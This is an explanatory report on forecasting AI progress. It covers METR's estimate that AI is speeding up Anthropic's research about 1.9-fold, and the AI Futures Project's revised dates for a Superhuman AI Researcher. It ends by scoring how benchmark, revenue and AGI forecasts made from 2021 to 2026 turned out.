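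Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain in labor would make research 3.9 times faster, about twice what METR measured.

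In May, METR found that an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic for basic facts about a survey in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

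### How far the measurement can be trusted

The 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends as much on how fast Anthropic improved before October 2025 as on how fast it has improved since. METR listed reasons to think the earlier pace was unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Its data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the acceleration look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

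A comparison with one company's past also depends heavily on a few models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR got a higher number because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, which someone could have argued for from the public models alone. Much of the evidence for a lasting speedup therefore comes from models that nobody outside the company can test.

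Studying one company is less of a problem for a forecast than for a survey of the industry, because only one company has to build AGI and Anthropic's models are among the strongest. But some of a company's progress can come from ideas that are new to it but that its competitors already had, and that kind of progress ends when it catches up.

The index consists mainly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress at the work that matters most in research, such as choosing which questions to pursue. A March 2026 research update in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. But METR also saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. Employees told METR that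 AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone, with some signs that this would soon change.

These objections don't eliminate the acceleration, but together they are a good reason to place 1.9 in the upper half of the plausible range for AI research in general. The returns to research also remain almost unmeasured, because a single rise in pace is compatible with r below 1. Showing that r is above 1 would require evidence that the pace keeps rising as AI improves, after allowing for growth in computing power. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it said it wasn't confident.

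Outsiders can't check this judgment, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Its staff didn't fully agree, and they thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

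Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

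Hype is a less likely explanation for the finding than it might seem, because Anthropic's published figures had been lower than its private ones. The company did have a motive to exaggerate, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November and could gain from appearing to pull ahead. But in August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that document gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

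Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low number, because a doubling of its pace is a threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a faster pace to a date

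A forecaster who accepts METR's estimate still has to decide whether the pace will keep rising. A milestone that is six years away in November 2026 at the 2024–2025 pace would arrive in November 2032 if that pace held, and sooner if it rose.

| Pace compared with 2024–2025 | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| The same | November 2032 |
| 1.4 times as fast, and constant | Early 2031 |
| 1.9 times as fast, and constant | January 2030 |
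| 1.9 times as fast, doubling every year | July 2028 |

The speedup METR measured moves the date almost three years earlier. Assuming the pace keeps doubling, which METR didn't measure, moves it another year and a half earlier.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used both kinds of reasoning when they responded to METR on November 10. Their main tool is the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over coding and improves at "research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running. The model runs many times with different values for the quantities the forecasters are unsure about, and records when each milestone arrives in each run.

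Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's finding implied a speedup of 1.7 from AI, far more than their model had led them to expect. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given a speedup that large by November a chance of under 4%. It also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* story, although the group had judged in August that events were moving more slowly than the story. They stressed that making a company's research 1.7 times faster is a much larger gain than making its employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, speeding up research that much takes a labor uplift of about 2.6.

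They then tried several ways to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which AI researchers working alone are worth more to a company than the best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste, with no further speedup from automation | July or September 2027, depending on whether uncertainty about the parameters is included |
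| Extend staff reports of their own uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research uplift that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, July 2027 if all the speedup came in the past year |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, in which better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
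| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

Most of these dates are close together, but they share much of their evidence. Several come from extending Anthropic's data, and two depend on the self-reports that METR trusted least. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, also extended Anthropic's automation figures and got nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027, which confirms the group's arithmetic but adds no new evidence.

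The February date has a further weakness. Runs that gave a speedup of 1.7 by November were rare, so filtering for them selects the simulated worlds in which everything goes unusually fast. Filtering is right if the model is sound and the speedup really is 1.7. But raising a 4% chance to even odds requires a likelihood ratio of 24, which is hard to defend given METR's own range. The forecasters could reply that the report also shows their model to be wrong, and they did look for the error, without reaching a firm conclusion. But if the model is wrong, its remaining runs are a poor guide to the next few months.

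The simple extrapolations don't have this problem, and they better support the group's view that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They still assume that recent rates will continue and that the forecasters have put the threshold in the right place. Lifland and colleagues said they published quickly because of the urgency and that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their earliest date, February 2027, is less than three months away, so it will soon be tested.

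Reactions to METR's report depended on what people had expected. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, and argued that anyone who changed theirs a lot must have misjudged the situation beforehand. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the line that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

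### How the same forecasters' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published its reasoning and its dates since April 2025, so anyone can follow how its members changed their minds.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Full automation of a company's coding | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 |
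| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All contributors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

Lifland's dates moved about two years later during 2025, after critics found mistakes in the first model and the group built a new one. His dates then moved about five years earlier in eleven months. The true shift is probably larger, because a Superhuman AI Researcher comes after automated coding, although the group also made its definitions somewhat easier to meet in August. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so it has moved much less. In February 2026, Kwa built a simplified, eight-parameter version of the group's model, which gave a date of about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. This suggests that the model's structure didn't force an early date and that the later changes came largely from the forecasters' inputs.

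Critics can fairly ask whether forecasts that change this much are useful. Calibrated forecasts can change a lot, but only so often. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance and later raises some of them to 50%. If she is calibrated, half of those will happen, so she can raise at most a fifth of the events. Otherwise more than 10% of all the events would happen, and her original forecast would have been too low. In December 2025 Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by the middle of 2027, and eleven months later he thought an even harder milestone was likely by the end of 2027. A calibrated forecaster should make a jump like that on no more than about one in five of her 10% forecasts, so a single jump is unusual but doesn't discredit his forecasts.

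The group's 2025 revisions corrected its own mistakes, but it made the November 2026 revision in response to new measurements, as forecasters should. However, METR's estimate was the largest single influence on that revision, and its uncertainty range runs from a modest speedup to a tripling. If Anthropic's next models improve at 1.3 times the old pace, the same methods will move the dates later again, probably by a year or more.

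## How forecasts of AI progress from 2021 to 2026 were scored

Nobody can score an AGI forecast yet, but many shorter-range predictions about AI have reached their target dates since 2021. Survey respondents and forecasting contest participants mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while people who publicly named a date for something dramatic mostly expected it too soon.

### The first benchmark contests

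In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that a new model scored 50.3% on June 30, 2022.

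The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They expected a top score of 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of their forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of whether models can recognize images altered to fool them.

A delay of one day would have made the MATH forecast look far better, and Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% in 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

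In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that AI then scored 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. He had looked at overall trends and listed possible improvements, such as better prompting and more training data. He expected these improvements to add about 14 points on MATH, and the score rose by 18. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt, while the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

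Steinhardt had thought AI experts were worse forecasters than generalists, based on what the experts told him in hallway conversations. In formal contests, where they had some incentive to be right, the experts did better than the generalists. This may be partly because experts who register forecasts are more likely to be good at forecasting, but Steinhardt guessed that effort also mattered.

### The 2022 tournament

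Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of the AI questions.

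| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four questions were independent, the likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' forecasts would be about 65. But all four results came largely from the same improvement in language models. If the questions amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3.

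Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

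The tournament's teams also explained their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Rose Hadshar, who summarized their arguments with the institute, quotes one team's view that the main difference was between "projecting from very recent trends" and "taking the long view". Those who took the long view pointed to about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the domain experts' was 2046, though only nine domain experts answered.

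### A survey that straddled a breakthrough

The AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual outcomes.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
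| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

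These forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021 and 2022, but the respondents had some luck with timing. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement.

The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had extrapolated growth by a factor of two to three a year, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion.

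Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and similar weapons, and for models acting on their own. The respondents' median probabilities had been 60%, 30% and 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

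### The expert panel's near-term forecasts

The LEAP panel, which expects AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does, has also made some forecasts of AI progress that proved too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its experts gave even odds that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

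In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected AI to score 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost at once. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, and GPT-5.2 added only two more. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15. Both scores are well above the 2026 forecast, but on such a small set a few problems make a large difference.

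The third miss was on METR's time horizon. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two weeks before the survey opened. Todd says that AI reached most people's forecast in April. The model was released that month, but METR didn't publish its first measurement until May, and that measurement was still slightly below the experts' median.

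The experts also gave even odds that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. It may already have reached that, because GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon, judging by earlier models, is probably eight to ten hours.

Todd, a member of the panel, made higher forecasts than most, but they had similar problems. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow. He had expected FrontierMath scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He may also have been too optimistic in expecting frontier AI companies to reach $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026.

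### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says that as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

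| Forecaster | Forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem or similar |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance in 2025 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | About 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the source of the 60% figure, also counted AI that substantially helped people solve a problem, so its question was easier to satisfy. McLau was also wrong, but by about nine months, while the researchers' median was off by about 28 years. However, the median alone doesn't show how much probability the researchers put on the next two years, and so how surprised they should have been.

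The gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights is smaller than Todd had expected, but it remains. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a review of AI in mathematics, estimates that AI can solve a well-defined research problem 90% of the time. But it also lists 49 open problems collected for FrontierMath, of which only ten had been solved by autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

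### Cotra's forecast and the grading of AI 2027

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the best AI model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, but she began to doubt it within weeks. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) explains how she had made it. The best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the horizon had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

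In February METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once. Cotra concluded that after ten more months of progress, AI would probably succeed at 24-hour tasks more than half the time, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If METR's November estimate of about 40 hours is right, her January median was too low, though the result was at the edge of her range. Her February guess now looks too high, unless a much stronger model appears by the end of December.

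The AI Futures Project has twice graded *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of events with the pace in the story. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the story's pace on quantitative measures. The average of all 15 predictions was 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead, which gave the lower figure.

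The results varied a lot between measures. The story had the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the story's $18 billion. The speedup that AI gives to AI research scored worst, at 17% of the predicted pace. In the comments on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the group had since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. The speedup therefore grew at close to the forecast rate, but from a lower starting level.

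By August the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%. Some of the increase may be because the AI Futures Project removed old predictions, including the failed ones about mid-2025 benchmarks and several about computing power. Revenue had also grown faster than in the story. By Todd's figures, the story's leading company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The group's largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, although it now doubts that it chose a good survey to measure this. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern. The story was also wrong that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

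Outside checks are useful because forecasters who grade their own work can choose the measures and the weights. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the scenario to be about a month ahead of reality at the end of September 2025. Over six months, that means reality moved at about 80% of the scenario's pace, which is faster than the group estimated when it first graded itself.

In 2021 Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI in a post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten later judged mostly right. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He was also wrong to expect a rise in AI-generated propaganda.

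### Company leaders and skeptics

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collected dated public claims about AI and graded those whose dates had passed. Most of the claims about 2025 had overestimated AI, the opposite of what Todd found. Both findings can be right, because people who expect something dramatic are more likely to announce it, as Taylor notes, while surveys also include people who expect little.

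| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false, by Taylor's grading |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | False by September 2025, by Taylor's grading |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025: models will work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Roughly right, if METR's 12-hour horizon at 50% success counts |
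| Eric Schmidt, 2025: world-class AI mathematicians are likely within a year | Roughly right |
| Gary Marcus, 2025: no AI system will do more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct |
| Anthropic, 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open until early 2027 |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence in 2025 or, if not, 2026 "for sure" | Open until December 31 |

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, but that is a weaker claim than 90% of all code, and it came later. Taylor also argues that the number of lines is a poor measure of how much of the work AI has done.

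Todd thinks company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18. By that rule, Anthropic's two-year forecast from early 2025 would come true between 2027 and 2031. But Todd made the rule after seeing the results, and it is based on claims about narrower achievements. Musk's claim about 2025 and several other claims about AGI have already failed, and no company leader's AGI date has yet come true.

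Skeptics were right about those dates. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus calls projections that AGI was close "widely off the mark", which is true of those whose dates have passed. He was less accurate about mathematics, where, according to Todd, he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Skeptics can also underestimate AI progress. In 2023 Taylor suspected that AI would still be unable in 2025 to solve word puzzles that require a sentence with an exact pattern of repeated words. AI could solve them by then, which Taylor credits mainly to reasoning models.

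### Recent trend, older trend or judgment

In early 2025, forecasters had to decide whether AI progress would continue at its recent faster pace or return to the older one. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the two, and that progress followed the faster trend.

The time horizon provides the clearest comparison. It kept doubling about every four months. LEAP forecast a rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 at the end of December, which is 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months. That matches the older pace, though the panelists may not have calculated it that way. Four-month doublings would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

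Extrapolating the recent trend did not always work, however. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents both predicted that rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified would continue, but scores were already high and rose more slowly. Respondents who extrapolated two- or threefold revenue growth forecast too low because growth sped up. The record before 2022 would not have led a forecaster to predict that MATH scores would rise from 7% to 50% in a year.

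Evidence on whether trends beat unaided judgment comes mainly from the 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but didn't beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, including many about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so they don't show that a simple trend would have beaten the forecasters on the AI questions alone. Steinhardt's good AI forecasts in 2022 combined trends with a list of likely improvements. The poor estimate of 2054 came from a survey that asked researchers for a date.

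### Limits of the record

Most of the scored forecasts are about benchmarks and revenue. Someone who knew in early 2025 that the faster trend would continue could have done well on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and revenue, so accurate forecasts of all four are closer to one success than to four. The record is also short, and its best-scored part covers about two years in which the trend did not break.

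Forecasts of things that are harder to measure have been less consistent. Open Philanthropy analyzed an earlier Metaculus tournament in which forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. People who predicted huge effects were wrong, including a commentator who said in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

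In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes the claim that AI would improve quickly, which has proved correct, from the claim that it would transform the world, which it hasn't done. Naam credits some AI forecasters with stunningly accurate predictions but argues that their graphs don't accurately show what AI can do in real research. These are good reasons not to treat an accurate benchmark forecast as an accurate AGI forecast.

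But the small economic effects so far are also weak evidence against short timelines, because many people with short timelines expected them. *AI 2027* places AI's largest effects in 2027 and later. Matthew Barnett, who doesn't expect economic growth above 15% in any year through 2029, predicted that the story would look roughly correct until around 2027. If both sides expect the same events before 2027, the accuracy of the story's early chapters is little evidence for its later ones. Lifland agrees that there may be no single result that settles the question before AGI, but thinks careful observers will find some evidence by then.

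The 2022 tournament also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. Those views were about catastrophe, not AGI dates, but the result is a reason for caution about trusting someone's AGI date because they forecast benchmarks well for a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find out which early results predict later ones.

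The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five domain experts who answered gave it 9%.
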